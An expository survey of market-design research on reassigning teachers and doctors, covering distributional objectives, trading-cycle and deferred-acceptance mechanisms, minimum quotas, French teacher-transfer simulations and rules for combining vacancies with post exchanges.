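A region can fill all its posts and still be short of experienced teachers. *Market Design for Distributional Objectives in (Re)assignment* (Combe, Dur and colleagues, 2022) reports that Rennes, the most attractive region in France, has 7.4 teachers over 50 for every teacher under 30. The ratio is 1.1 in Créteil and 1.6 in Versailles, both on the outskirts of Paris. About half of the tenured teachers who ask to change region work in one of these two. Among mathematics teachers who ask to change, 52% work in Créteil or Versailles, and only 3% rank either region first. About half of all new teachers start their careers in Créteil, Versailles or Amiens, and several studies have found that pupils learn less from teachers in their first years of teaching.

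IPP's *How can we improve teachers’ mobility without penalising the least attractive school* warns that letting more teachers move without safeguards may widen the differences in experience between regions. An authority that wants to prevent this needs a rule that accounts for which teachers work in each place, as well as how many.

### Types and distributions

A type is any category the authority cares about, such as a level of experience or a subject. A type distribution lists how many people of each type work at each institution, so three schools and four types give a list of 12 numbers. A distributional objective is a function f that gives every distribution a score, higher for better ones. For example, f could be 1 if every school has at least two experienced teachers and 0 otherwise.

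An assignment can improve on the status quo in two senses. One compares overall scores and requires only that f does not fall. The other compares each institution's staff with its own staff at the start. Each institution has a ranking of types, and its new staff is at least as good if, for every type, it has at least as many people of that type or a higher-ranked one. Take a school with ten teachers that ranks experience highly:

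| | Senior | Senior or mid-career | All teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| First alternative | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Second alternative | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The first alternative is an improvement. The second gives the school one more senior teacher and one more novice but two fewer mid-career teachers. Whether that is better depends on how much a senior teacher is worth, so the comparison cannot rank this alternative. Combe and colleagues call this Lorenz dominance too, since it compares running totals, but here the totals count staff by type instead of missing teachers.

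### Six teachers in two districts

Hafalir, Kojima and Yenmez (2022), in *Efficient Market Design with Distributional Objectives*, asked whether a rule can protect an overall score and also treat people well. (The 2025 version of the paper has the title *Market Design with Distributional Objectives*.) They looked for a mechanism with four properties:

- The score never falls below its level at the status quo.
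- Nobody gets a worse post than the one she has.
- The mechanism is strategy-proof.
- The outcome is constrained efficient: no other assignment that keeps the score at or above its starting level would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

For some objectives, no mechanism has all four. Their example concerns pupils, but it works equally well for teachers. A northern district has posts 1, 2 and 3, and a southern district has posts 4, 5 and 6. Each district has one novice (N), one mid-career teacher (M) and one senior teacher (S), and the authority wants to keep it that way. The labels below give each teacher's type and present post:

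| Teacher | Posts she prefers to her own, best first |
|---|---|
| N1 | 6 |
| M2 | 6 |
| S3 | 5, 4 |
| N4 | 3 |
| M5 | 3 |
| S6 | 1, 2 |

Anyone who leaves a district must make way for someone of the same type. If N1 goes to post 6, N4 has to come north, and the only northern post she wants is 3. That leaves S3 with post 4 and S6 with post 1. The same reasoning applies if M2 goes to post 6 instead. If neither of them moves, nobody can. So there are only two ways to improve on the status quo:

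1. N1 swaps with S6, and S3 swaps with N4.
2. M2 swaps with S6, and S3 swaps with M5.

Each of these swaps alone would upset the balance. For instance, the first swap in the first outcome would leave the north with two senior teachers and no novice, and the second swap corrects this.

Whichever outcome a constrained efficient mechanism would choose, either S3 or S6 can gain by lying. S3 prefers the second outcome, which gives her post 5 instead of post 4. If the mechanism would choose the first, she can claim that she would move only to post 5. The first outcome then violates her stated wishes, so the mechanism must choose the second. If the mechanism would choose the second, S6 can get the first by claiming that she would move only to post 1.

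In this example, the authority can have any three of the properties. If it leaves everyone in place, for instance, nobody can gain by lying, nobody is worse off and the districts stay balanced, but four teachers miss out on better posts.

### Which objectives avoid the problem

Hafalir and colleagues identify a condition on f, called pseudo M♮-concavity (M♮ is read "M-natural"), under which all four properties are compatible. The idea is that moving two distributions one step towards each other never produces a distribution worse than the worse of the two. A step removes one person from an entry where the first distribution has more people and adds one to the same entry in the second. If necessary, it can also make the opposite change in one other entry.

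Formally, let x and y be two feasible distributions, and let xᵢ be the number of people in entry i, where each entry is one type at one school. Let eᵢ be the distribution with one person in entry i and nobody anywhere else. The objective f is pseudo M♮-concave if, for every such x and y and every i with xᵢ > yᵢ, at least one of these conditions holds:

- min{f(x − eᵢ), f(y + eᵢ)} ≥ min{f(x), f(y)}
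- there is an entry j with xⱼ < yⱼ for which min{f(x − eᵢ + eⱼ), f(y + eᵢ − eⱼ)} ≥ min{f(x), f(y)}

The new distributions must also be feasible, so no school can exceed its capacity.

The two-district objective fails this test. Let x be the first outcome and y the second, so that post 3 has a novice in x and a mid-career teacher in y. Removing the novice from x leaves the north without one. Every other post is full, so the only way to compensate is to put a mid-career teacher in post 3. The north would then have two mid-career teachers and still no novice.

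Many practical objectives pass:

| Objective | Pseudo M♮-concave? |
|---|---|
| Keep each school's total staff between a floor and a ceiling | Yes |
| Keep the number of each type at each school between a floor and a ceiling | Yes |
| Let no district's total staff fall | Yes |
| Combine the two previous objectives | Yes |
| Minimise the largest gap between any entry and its ideal number | Yes |
| Keep the number of each type in each district between a floor and a ceiling | Not always |

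The limits in the first four rows are nested. A limit on senior teachers at a school covers some of that school's staff, and a limit on the school's staff covers part of the district's. A district-wide limit on senior teachers breaks this nesting because it covers only some of the staff at each of several schools. An authority can therefore require every school to keep two senior teachers, but it may have problems if it requires every district to keep 20 at any mix of schools.

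Hafalir and colleagues also prove that f is pseudo M♮-concave exactly when, for every threshold, the distributions that score at least that much form an M♮-convex set. These sets extend the M-convex sets from the rounding problem to vectors with different totals. As with M-convex sets, the intersection of two M♮-convex sets may not be M♮-convex, so an authority cannot assume that combining two acceptable objectives produces an acceptable one.

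### Trading cycles that protect a score

When the objective is pseudo M♮-concave, a version of top trading cycles (TTC) has all four properties. In this version, people trade with entries, such as "novice at Hill School", instead of with the holders of particular posts:

1. Each entry points to a person who could give up her present place while someone of the entry's type joined the entry's school, without the score falling below the status quo. People already in the entry come first, and a fixed order ranks everyone else. An entry with nobody to point to drops out.
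2. Each person points to the school she likes best among those where the entry for her own type remains.
3. Everyone in a cycle takes the place she points to and leaves the procedure.
4. The office updates the distribution and repeats the process with the people who remain.

Suppose Hill School has a senior teacher and a novice, Lake School has two novices, and both schools are full. All four teachers want to change schools, and the authority wants Hill to keep at least one senior teacher. The entry for novices at Hill can point to the novice there, but not to the senior teacher, because replacing her with a novice would leave Hill with no senior teacher. So Hill's novice swaps with one of Lake's novices. After that, the entry for novices at Hill can no longer point to anyone, and the other two teachers stay where they are.

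In the two-district example, this procedure would move nobody, because it carries out only one cycle at a time and each useful swap breaks the balance by itself. Pseudo M♮-concavity guarantees that carrying out cycles individually misses no improvement.

Unlike ordinary TTC, the procedure can also fill vacancies. An entry at a school with spare room can point to someone at another school, as long as the other school can release her. If the authority sets each surplus school's floor and each shortage school's ceiling at that school's target, the procedure stays within the limits of the transfer model while letting teachers rank their posts. It doesn't spread the remaining shortages evenly, though, because every outcome within the limits gets the same score.

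The guarantee about the score is also weak, because the score may stay the same. If every teacher likes her present post best, nothing changes, however bad the distribution is. If an early exchange raises the score, later ones can undo the gain, because the procedure always compares the score with that of the status quo. The objective only restricts which exchanges are allowed, and within that restriction the procedure considers only teachers' preferences.

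### Protecting each school separately

Combe, Dur and colleagues (2025), in a later version of their paper, justify a mechanism that protects every school's own distribution. It is called status-quo improving cycles and chains. It covers new teachers and vacant posts as well as exchanges, and it works as follows:

1. Each school points to the teacher it ranks lowest among its original staff who are still waiting.
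2. A teacher may point to a school if replacing the person it points to with her would leave its staff at least as good as at the status quo. While new teachers remain, she may also point to a school with a vacancy if it finds her acceptable. She chooses her favourite among these schools, which always include her own.
3. If a cycle of replacements forms, the teachers in it trade places.
4. If there is no such cycle, the office picks a new teacher in a fixed order and follows the arrows from her until they reach a vacancy. Everyone in this chain moves along by one place.
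5. The process repeats with the teachers who remain.

In slides presented in Toulouse, Combe, Dur and colleagues (2026) work through an example with four schools. Schools A and B rank experience highly, while C and D prefer less experienced teachers. A and C have two posts each, B has one, and D has one, which is vacant.

| Teacher | Experience | Present school | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hema | High | A | D, B, C, A |
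| Leela | Low | A | B, C, A |
| Meera | Medium | B | D, C, B |
| Harini | High | C | A, C |
| Mala | Medium | C | B, A, C |
| Hansa | High | None (new) | B, A, C, D |

A starts by pointing to Leela, B to Meera and C to Harini. Leela wants to go to B, but she has less experience than Meera, so she has to point to C. Harini points to A, so she and Leela swap.

Next, A points to Hema and C to Mala. Hema and Meera both want the vacancy at D, while Mala and Hansa want B, so no cycle forms. The office starts a chain with Hansa, who takes Meera's post at B, and Meera takes the vacancy at D.

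Only Hema and Mala remain. Hema wants C, and Mala wants A. On its own, their swap would hurt both schools, because A would lose experience and C would gain it. But A has already exchanged Leela for Harini, so after the second swap it has teachers with high and medium experience, still better than the high and low it started with. C also keeps some of its earlier gain. The swap goes ahead, so all five existing teachers get better posts, Hansa gets her first choice and every school improves.

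The mechanism tracks these gains with a counter, B(θ), for each school and each type θ. B(θ) is the number of teachers of type θ or better who have arrived, minus the number of original staff of type θ or better who have left. If a teacher of a lower-ranked type replaces one of a higher-ranked type, B falls by one for the higher type and every type between the two. The mechanism allows the replacement only if B is at least 1 for all of these types. B therefore never becomes negative, which by definition means the school's staff is at least as good as before.

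Block exchange has no such counter. In the earlier example with North and South, one order of trades left Sunita unable to replace Nalini at North, even though Sara's arrival had already improved North's staff. The counter would have allowed that replacement.

Combe and colleagues prove that the mechanism is strategy-proof and constrained efficient, meaning that no teacher could get a better post without harming another teacher or leaving some school worse off than it was at the start. Teachers can safely report their true preferences for much the same reason as in TTC. The set of schools open to a teacher may shrink while she waits, but nothing she reports can change which schools become unavailable to her.

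The order in which schools release staff also matters. According to Combe and colleagues, changing any of the pointing rules except the tie-breaks may invalidate one of the guarantees.

### From better schools to a more equal system

Improving each school's staff by its own ranking can make the system less equal. Suppose one school has teachers with one and nine years of experience, and another has teachers with two and 12 years. The averages are five and seven years, so the authority ranks more experienced teachers higher for the first school and less experienced teachers higher for the second. If the teachers with one and 12 years swap, both schools improve by their own rankings. But the averages are now 10.5 and 1.5 years, and the gap has grown from two years to nine.

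The swap overshoots because each school has only two teachers. At schools with 100 teachers each, the same swap would change each average by only 0.11 years. Combe and colleagues use this fact to connect the mechanism to standard measures of inequality, such as the Gini index. They calculate whether a little more experience in each region would raise or lower inequality across the country, and set the region's ranking accordingly. If most teachers don't take part, the transfers are too small to reverse these effects, so any assignment that improves every region's staff does not increase inequality. In France, 96.5% of teachers did not take part in 2013.

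They also show that no strategy-proof mechanism that respects teachers' right to stay can produce less inequality than theirs whenever less is possible.

This design is awkward for a system with shortages because the 2026 version counts an empty post as a teacher with no experience. Filling a vacancy in a region with experienced staff therefore raises the region's average experience and can increase inequality, so these regions rank an empty post above a teacher with any experience. Under a headcount criterion, filling the vacancy would count as progress.

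### The French results

Combe and colleagues tested the mechanism on French data from 2013. The sample has 5,833 tenured and 4,627 new teachers in eight subjects, who rank 25 regions. It excludes couples who applied together. Because teachers' lists may be incomplete, Combe and colleagues estimated preferences by assuming that each teacher got her favourite among the regions her priority allowed.

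The 2026 slides compare the mechanism with three others. The first drops the protection for regions, so teachers can trade freely as long as nobody loses her post. The second is a relaxed version of the mechanism, and the third is the current French rule. The experience ratio is the average experience in the top fifth of regions divided by the average in the bottom fifth. It was 1.358 before any transfers. A lower average rank means teachers got regions nearer the top of their lists.

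| | Cycles and chains | Without protection for regions | Relaxed version | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience ratio | 1.358 | 1.376 | 1.379 | 1.391 |
| Teachers moved or newly assigned | 4,977 | 5,765 | 5,853 | 5,646 |
| Tenured teachers leaving the bottom fifth of regions | 190 | 787 | 1,142 | 915 |
| Average rank, all teachers | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Average rank, tenured teachers | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
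| Average rank, new teachers | 11.5 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 14.6 |

On this measure, the mechanism only stops the experience gap from growing, while the other three widen it, although it is described in the abstract of the 2025 version as reducing the gap more effectively than the alternatives. In the 2022 version, the mechanism sent 1,344 teachers with one or two years of experience to the three regions with the youngest staff, compared with 1,844 when regions had no protection.

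The 2025 abstract also reports higher average welfare for teachers. The table shows that, compared with the current rule, new teachers get regions about three places higher on their lists, while tenured teachers get regions about one place lower. *A Market Design Solution to the Unequal Distribution of Teachers in Schools* (2021), an early draft of the paper, explains that this happens because fewer tenured teachers leave unpopular regions, so fewer new teachers have to replace them.

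### What tenured teachers give up

The mechanism's drawbacks fall mostly on tenured teachers in the regions it is meant to help. Under free exchange, 787 of them leave the bottom fifth of regions, compared with only 190 under cycles and chains. A region that ranks experience highly can release an experienced teacher only if someone at least as experienced replaces her or earlier gains make up for the loss, and few experienced teachers want to move there. In the 2021 draft, 1,598 tenured teachers across all regions moved under the mechanism, compared with 2,470 under free exchange.

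Many of these teachers have reason to feel cheated. Tenured teachers commonly spend a few years in an unpopular region to earn priority points for a move to a better one (Combe, Dur and colleagues, 2021), and under the new mechanism those points may no longer be enough for them to leave.

Making Créteil and Versailles harder to leave could also undermine the results over time. New teachers dislike these regions less than tenured teachers do, and Combe and colleagues suggest that many see a first post there as a stepping stone. If leaving became hard, new teachers might rank the regions lower or avoid the profession. The simulations don't capture this because they cover a single year and keep preferences fixed.

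Combe and colleagues have tried two ways of reducing this drawback. The 2022 version lets experienced teachers leave the three youngest regions as long as a teacher of any experience level replaces them. In simulation, 5,554 teachers moved or got a first post, compared with 5,864 under the current rule, and the average rank was 7.3 rather than 8.3. The distribution of experience stayed close to that of the strict mechanism.

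The relaxed version in the 2026 slides puts the three most disadvantaged regions at the top of every new teacher's list, regardless of her preferences, and gives some experienced teachers in the bottom fifth of regions priority elsewhere. More tenured teachers leave those regions than under any other rule in the table, but new teachers get their worst average rank. The experience ratio is slightly higher than under free exchange, though still lower than under the current rule.

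Protecting regions reduces mobility even more when the mechanism must also respect priorities. Combe and colleagues designed a version of deferred acceptance that does both, partly by giving new teachers the first claim on vacant posts. In the 2022 simulation, no tenured teachers moved under this mechanism, compared with 894 under a similar rule that did not protect regions. Experienced teachers could not leave the disadvantaged regions because nobody suitable would replace them. They still had priority for the posts they wanted elsewhere, so other tenured teachers could not take those posts. The protection also failed in its purpose, since the three regions with the oldest staff ended up with a less suitable mix of experience than they would have had without it.

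## Priorities, vacancies and minimum staffing

Respecting priorities can stop people from moving, as in the French simulations, and can also leave posts empty. If people have strict preferences and a rule respects every priority, the authority cannot choose how many vacancies each institution has. To fill a remote post, it has to override someone's priority, change the rules or force someone to take it.

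### Why the same posts stay empty

An assignment is stable if it is individually rational, gives nobody justified envy and wastes no post. A post goes to waste if it is empty and someone would rather have it than her own post and could take it without breaking any limit. Suppose three new doctors apply to three hospitals:

| Doctor | Ranking | | Hospital | Posts | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
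| Padma | City, Lake, Hill | | City | 1 | Reena, Padma, Sita |
| Reena | Lake, City, Hill | | Lake | 1 | Padma, Reena, Sita |
| Sita | City, Lake, Hill | | Hill | 2 | Padma, Reena, Sita |

The two stable assignments send Padma to City and Reena to Lake, or the other way round. In both, Sita goes to Hill and Hill's second post stays empty. An authority could fill that post with Reena and leave Lake's post empty, but Reena would then have a claim on the post at Lake.

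This is an instance of the rural hospitals theorem, which *Classified Stable Matching* (2009) states in three parts:

- Each hospital fills the same number of posts in every stable assignment.
- The same doctors get posts in every stable assignment.
- A hospital with an empty post gets exactly the same doctors in every stable assignment.

*Finding all stable matchings with assignment constraints* (2022) traces the rural hospitals theorem to McVitie and Wilson, who showed in 1970 that the same participants are matched in every stable one-to-one matching. In *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals*, Roth (1986) added that a hospital with unfilled posts gets the same doctors in every stable matching, so a different stable mechanism would not bring an understaffed rural hospital more or better doctors.

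To see why, suppose each hospital has one post, and post p is filled in one stable assignment, X, but empty in another, Y.

1. The doctor who holds p in X must have a better post in Y, or she would claim p there.
2. In X, somebody with higher priority must hold that better post, or the first doctor would have a claim on it.
3. This second doctor must also have a better post in Y than in X, or she would have justified envy of the first doctor in Y.
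4. The same reasoning leads to a third doctor, a fourth and so on. If a doctor appeared twice, we could trace the chain back until somebody held p in Y, but nobody does. The chain would therefore need infinitely many doctors, which is impossible.

The theorem assumes strict rankings. *A Continuum Model of Stable Matching With Finite Capacities* (2022) notes that the theorem can fail with ties. If a doctor likes two posts equally and nobody else wants either, the authority can fill whichever it chooses. The transfer model depends on this freedom, because its teachers are indifferent among the schools they accept.

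*Stability in Repeated Matching Markets* (2020) offers another approach, based on the fact that hospitals recruit every year while each new doctor takes part only once. A clearing house could send a popular hospital fewer doctors than it wants and penalise it in later years if it hires outside the system. That threat could sustain an assignment that would be unstable if the hospitals recruited only once.

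### Guaranteeing a minimum

An authority can also require every institution to get a minimum number of people. Ueda, Fragiadakis and colleagues (2012), in *Strategy-proof mechanisms for two-sided matching with minimum and maximum quotas*, proposed two ways to adapt deferred acceptance (DA) to such minimums, and the group later published a journal article on the problem, *Strategyproof matching with minimum quotas* (Fragiadakis, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2016). Their example concerns students and laboratories, but it works equally well with doctors. Each hospital must get at least one of five doctors and can take up to three:

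| Doctor | Ranking | | Hospital | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | City, Lake, Hill | | City | Tara, Veena, Priya, Rani, Uma |
| Rani | Lake, City, Hill | | Lake | Priya, Uma, Tara, Veena, Rani |
| Tara | Lake, Hill, City | | Hill | Priya, Rani, Uma, Veena, Tara |
| Uma | Lake, Hill, City | | | |
| Veena | Lake, City, Hill | | | |

Ordinary DA sends three doctors to Lake, two to City and none to Hill. The rural hospitals theorem implies that every other stable assignment sends the same number to each.

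The simplest remedy is to lower the capacities in advance until they add up to the number of doctors. With caps of two at City, two at Lake and one at Hill, DA sends Priya and Veena to City, Tara and Uma to Lake, and Rani to Hill. Nobody has justified envy, but a place at Lake is wasted, because Lake's actual capacity is three, Veena would rather be there, and City would still meet its minimum without her. Caps of one, three and one would have avoided this without creating justified envy. But the authority has to choose the caps before it sees the doctors' lists, since caps that depend on the lists may give doctors a reason to misreport.

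The extended-seat mechanism is more flexible:

1. Split each hospital in two. The standard part has as many places as the hospital's minimum and follows the hospital's own priorities. The extra part has the remaining places and follows a master list that ranks all the doctors.
2. On each doctor's list, insert each hospital's extra part straight after its standard part.
3. Run DA, but let the extra parts hold no more people in total than the number of doctors minus the sum of the minimums.

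Here that limit is two, so all three standard places must be filled. Suppose the master list is alphabetical. Uma gets Lake's standard place, and Rani, Tara and Veena apply for its extra places. Veena is last on the list, so she is rejected. She then takes City's standard place from Priya, who moves to an extra place there. Three doctors are now in extra places, and Tara is the lowest of them on the list, so she has to leave and goes to Hill.

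The multi-stage mechanism holds some doctors back instead:

1. Add up the minimums that are still unfilled, and set aside that many doctors from the bottom of the master list.
2. Run DA among the others, using the hospitals' full capacities, and make the results final.
3. Repeat with the remaining doctors. When the hospitals need all of them to meet the minimums, offer only the places that do so.

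In the example, the first stage sets aside Tara, Uma and Veena, and sends Priya to City and Rani to Lake. Only Hill's minimum is then unfilled, so the second stage sets aside only Veena. Tara and Uma both go to Lake, and Veena has to go to Hill.

| Mechanism | City | Lake | Hill | Justified envy | Wasted place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps of 2, 2 and 1 | Priya, Veena | Tara, Uma | Rani | None | Veena could move to Lake |
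| Extended seats | Priya, Veena | Rani, Uma | Tara | Tara and Veena envy Rani | Veena could move to Lake |
| Multi-stage | Priya | Rani, Tara, Uma | Veena | Veena envies Priya and Rani | None |

The multi-stage mechanism is unfair but not wasteful. The extended-seat version is both unfair and wasteful here, but its unfairness comes from the master list. If the extra places follow each hospital's own priorities, and the hospitals fill them one at a time in a fixed rotation, the result is the same as with the caps, which is wasteful but fair.

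Ueda and colleagues prove that both their mechanisms are strategy-proof and that nobody justifiably envies a person below her on the master list. They state that no strategy-proof mechanism can remove all justified envy when there are minimums. Fixed caps remove it if everyone accepts every hospital, but they may waste places. In their simulations, the multi-stage mechanism produced fewer objections than extended seats when the minimums were small, and more when they were large. Versions based on top trading cycles (TTC) are Pareto efficient but allow justified envy.

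All of these mechanisms assume that every doctor will accept every hospital. If Veena could refuse Hill, the multi-stage mechanism could not meet Hill's minimum. *Strategyproof Matching with Minimum Quotas and Initial Endowments* (2016) calls this assumption unrealistic and instead assumes that each person accepts the place she already has and that the status quo already meets every minimum. In *Pareto Efficient Strategy-proof School Choice Mechanism with Minimum Quotas and Initial Endowments*, Kurata, Hamada and colleagues combine similar protections with Pareto efficiency.

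These later mechanisms can stop a surplus institution from falling below its target, but they cannot guarantee that a shortage institution will reach its target, because by definition it starts below it. If people may refuse to move, no mechanism can guarantee that a post nobody wants will be filled.

### What fairness costs

The extended-seat mechanism turns minimums into a limit on the total number of extra places. Many other policies, such as a budget that covers all the posts in a district, limit several institutions together. *Fairness and efficiency trade-off in two-sided matching* (Cho, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) examines how much waste a mechanism can avoid under such limits if it is strategy-proof and leaves nobody with justified envy.

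They call a set of limits hereditary if taking people out of an allowed assignment always leaves an allowed one. Some hereditary limits also form an M♮-convex set, the condition that made it possible to improve the mix of staff through separate trades. The table shows whether a fair, strategy-proof mechanism can always avoid each kind of inefficiency:

| Inefficiency to avoid | A separate maximum for each institution | Hereditary and M♮-convex limits | All hereditary limits |
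|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed change that would help someone and harm nobody | No | No | No |
| An empty post that someone wants and could move to | Yes | No | No |
| The same, except where her move would give someone else justified envy | Yes | No | No |
| An empty post that someone wants and could take even if her present post still counted as filled | Yes | Yes | No |
| An institution with no staff, when someone without a post wants to go there and could | Yes | Yes | No |
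| Nobody in any post, when someone could have one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last guarantee is worth very little. Cho and colleagues prove that a mechanism can meet it while placing at most one person in the whole system.

A small example explains the third row. Yamini and Zoya are applying to a district with two posts that can afford to fill only one. Zoya has priority for post 1 but accepts only post 2, and Yamini has priority for post 2 but accepts only post 1. The mechanism has to hire one of them to avoid waste.

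1. Suppose it gives post 1 to Yamini. Zoya could falsely say that she would also accept post 1 as her second choice.
2. Yamini could not then have post 1, because Zoya would have justified envy.
3. Giving post 1 to Zoya would be wasteful, since her list puts post 2 first and nobody else wants it. The mechanism would have to give her post 2, so she gains from the lie.
4. If the mechanism had hired Zoya in the first place, Yamini could have used the same trick by adding post 2 to her list.

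With truthful lists, hiring either woman is fair and wastes nothing. The difficulty comes entirely from the incentive to misreport.

Cho and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard of fairness, under which each person may have justified envy of at most k others, but this doesn't always help. Suppose n people want n posts, the budget covers only n − 1 posts, and each person's favourite post is the one where she has the lowest priority. If the favourites are all different and the rankings run in a suitable circle, avoiding waste requires giving n − 1 people their first choice, which leaves the last person with justified envy of all of them.

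Two strategy-proof mechanisms for hereditary limits handle envy differently. One lets people choose in turn, in an order that matches the institutions' priorities as closely as possible. It is Pareto efficient, and in simulations it caused little envy when the institutions had similar priorities. The other keeps envy within any chosen bound but guarantees only a weak form of efficiency. In the simulations, allowing a little envy made people much better off than allowing none. *Compatible k-Relaxations of Fairness and Non-Wastefulness Under Hereditary Constraints* (2026) relaxes non-wastefulness as well as fairness.

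*Multi-Stage Generalized Deferred Acceptance Mechanism* (2023) extends the multi-stage idea to hereditary limits. Suppose two colleges have ten places each, and a reserve of extra places can go to one of them but not both. The first stage can assign ten students, since neither college can exceed ten whatever the students choose. If six go to one college and four to the other, the next stage can assign four more. The mechanism commits the reserve only when one college needs an eleventh place.

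### Vacancies and exchanges together

Many employers fill advertised vacancies by priority and also let staff exchange posts. In *Exchange Rights and Vacancy Priorities*, Ekici and Yenmez (2026) give the example of public schools in Colombia, where teachers can apply for published vacancies or request a mutual exchange. They cite similar arrangements in Turkey, Algeria and Spain, and ask when a single strategy-proof rule can respect both vacancy priorities and exchange rights.

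They assume a withdrawal condition, under which nobody else can have an incumbent's old post in the round when she takes a vacancy (an incumbent is someone who already holds a post). Employers often work this way because they publish a fixed list of vacancies before people apply, when the incumbent still holds her post. The condition suits a surplus school, which doesn't need to refill the post. But at a school that is already short of staff, each such departure adds to the shortage until at least the next round.

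Suppose Ann and Bob may exchange posts, and both can apply for one vacancy, for which Ann has the higher priority. Ann likes Bob's post best, then the vacancy, then her own post. Bob likes the vacancy best, then Ann's post, then his own. The withdrawal condition allows only four assignments:

| Assignment | Objection |
|---|---|
| Both stay | Both would rather exchange posts |
| They exchange posts | The vacancy stays empty, although Bob wants it |
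| Bob takes the vacancy and Ann stays | Ann wants the vacancy and has priority over Bob |
| Ann takes the vacancy and Bob stays | Both would rather exchange posts |

If Ann could take Bob's old post when he moved to the vacancy, both would get their first choice. If she cannot, every assignment is open to at least one objection.

Running the two procedures one after the other can fail even when this conflict cannot arise. Suppose only Ann can apply for the vacancy, and Bob wants to exchange with her. If the employer fills vacancies first, Ann may get the vacancy when she would rather have Bob's post, so she is better off pretending she doesn't want the vacancy. If exchanges come first, she may have to exchange with Bob when she would rather have the vacancy. American Airlines fills vacancies at its crew bases by seniority and then processes mutual transfers, and a flight attendant cannot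 undo a vacancy transfer.

### Conflict cycles

Ekici and Yenmez describe an employer's policy by who may exchange with whom, who may apply for each vacancy, and who has priority there. They draw a line between any two people who may exchange and between each vacancy and everyone who may apply for it. A conflict cycle is a closed loop of these lines with two features:

- It contains at least one vacancy and at least one line between two people who may exchange.
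- We can travel round it in a direction such that, at every vacancy, the person after it has higher priority than the person before it.

Ann, Bob and the vacancy form a conflict cycle, which runs from Bob to the vacancy, then to Ann and back to Bob. If Bob had the higher priority, the cycle would run in the opposite direction, so changing the priority order would not remove it.

Their main theorem states that a strategy-proof, individually rational rule can respect both exchange rights and vacancy priorities exactly when the policy has no conflict cycle. A rule respects exchange rights if no two people who are allowed to swap their original posts could do so and make one better off without making the other worse off.

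To see why a conflict cycle rules this out, suppose each person on it most wants what comes next on the cycle, then what comes before, then to stay. Because of the withdrawal condition, she can only exchange with a neighbour, take a neighbouring vacancy or stay. The two protections require every person and vacancy on the cycle to have a partner. That is impossible if their number is odd, as it is for Ann, Bob and the vacancy. If the number is even, there are two ways to pair everyone, and each gives some incumbent only her second choice. She can force the other pairing by claiming she would rather stay than accept her second choice.

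Changing the priorities cannot remove a conflict cycle if two staff who are linked by possible exchanges, directly or through others, can apply for the same vacancy. If each vacancy is open to at most one person from each group of linked staff, the employer can avoid conflict cycles by ranking the groups and using that ranking for every vacancy. Where all physics teachers may exchange posts, however, this restriction would allow only one of them to apply for each physics vacancy, which few authorities would accept.

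Limiting exchanges to two people can also leave two people who would both have gained by swapping with each other instead. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, consider three people who each like the next person's post best, then the previous person's, then their own. Whichever two swap, one gets her second choice and would rather have swapped with the third person, who would also have gained.

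### The propose-and-trade rule

When a policy has no conflict cycle, Ekici and Yenmez's propose-and-trade rule respects both kinds of claim. It combines the provisional offers of DA with the exchanges of TTC:

1. Each person points to her favourite remaining option, which may be her own post, the post of someone she may exchange with, or a vacancy that has not rejected her. Each vacancy provisionally goes to the applicant with the highest priority. The others point again.
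2. If incumbents form a cycle by pointing to each other's posts, they trade and leave. Anyone who points to her own post keeps it and leaves, and a newcomer with no acceptable option left leaves without a post. The procedure then returns to the first step.
3. If there are no more cycles or departures, everyone's pointers lead to a vacancy, either directly or through other people. The assignment of vacancy v has to wait for that of w if someone whose pointers lead to w has higher priority at v than its provisional holder.
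4. The office makes an assignment final when it is not waiting for any other. If several are waiting only for each other, it makes them final together. It then withdraws the posts that the successful incumbents have left, and returns to the first step.

An example shows why some assignments have to wait. Ann, Bob, Eve and Frank hold posts, and Carol and David are newcomers. Ann and Eve may each exchange with Bob or Frank.

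| Person | Ranking of acceptable options | | Vacancy | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Frank's post, Bob's post, v, own post | | v | Ann, Carol, David |
| Bob | Ann's post, Eve's post, own post | | w | David, Carol |
| Carol | y, w, v | | y | Eve, Carol |
| David | v, w | | | |
| Eve | y, Frank's post, own post | | | |
| Frank | Eve's post, own post | | | |

Eve has priority over Carol for y, so Carol points to w instead. David provisionally holds v. Ann has higher priority for v, but she is hoping for Frank's post. Frank wants Eve's post, and Eve is about to take y. The office therefore gives y to Eve but doesn't make David's assignment final.

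With Eve's post withdrawn, Frank keeps his own. Ann now points to Bob, who was already pointing to her, and they exchange posts. Carol gets w and David gets v. If Bob had preferred to stay, Ann would have turned to v and displaced David. In that case, giving v to David earlier would have violated Ann's priority.

This rule reduces to DA when nobody may exchange and to TTC when there are no vacancies. When there is no conflict cycle, it is strategy-proof. In that case, it also gives everyone their best result among the outcomes that respect both kinds of claim and that no group of incumbents could improve on through permitted exchanges.

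An employer can still use the rule when there is a conflict cycle, but the rule is then no longer strategy-proof. In the first example, the rule gives the vacancy to Bob and leaves Ann where she is, but she could have got the vacancy by ranking it first. Newcomers never have justified envy under the rule, and incumbents can have it only over a vacancy that they ranked below an exchange they hoped for. Replacing the rule with any strategy-proof one would make someone worse off in some cases.

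Refilling released posts in the same round would help Ann and Bob, but it can create new conflicts if priorities apply to those posts too. Suppose a newcomer, Carol, wants only Bob's old post and has priority over Ann for it. If Bob takes the vacancy, Carol gets his post, and Ann has to stay put although she has priority for the vacancy. Ekici and Yenmez show that no rule can meet all the requirements when there are at least three incumbents and one vacancy, anyone may exchange with anyone, everyone may apply for every post, and a single priority order covers all posts. In Mexico, teachers choose in order of seniority, and each post they leave becomes available to the next person in the same round. This allows longer chains of moves but doesn't protect exchange rights.

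### When nobody may stay

All these exchange rules let people keep their present posts, but some employers drop individual rationality and require everyone to move. *Complete Exchange Mechanisms* (Kitahara and Uno, 2025) cites the rotation of civil servants in South Korea, military postings in several countries, and teacher exchanges in Japan and China. Employers use rotation to prevent corruption, give staff wider experience or fill unpopular posts.

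In Kitahara and Uno's model, each division has one worker and must end up with a different one. The divisions rank the workers, but the workers have no say. Requiring every division to change workers conflicts with individual rationality, because if every division prefers its current worker, any complete exchange makes them all worse off.

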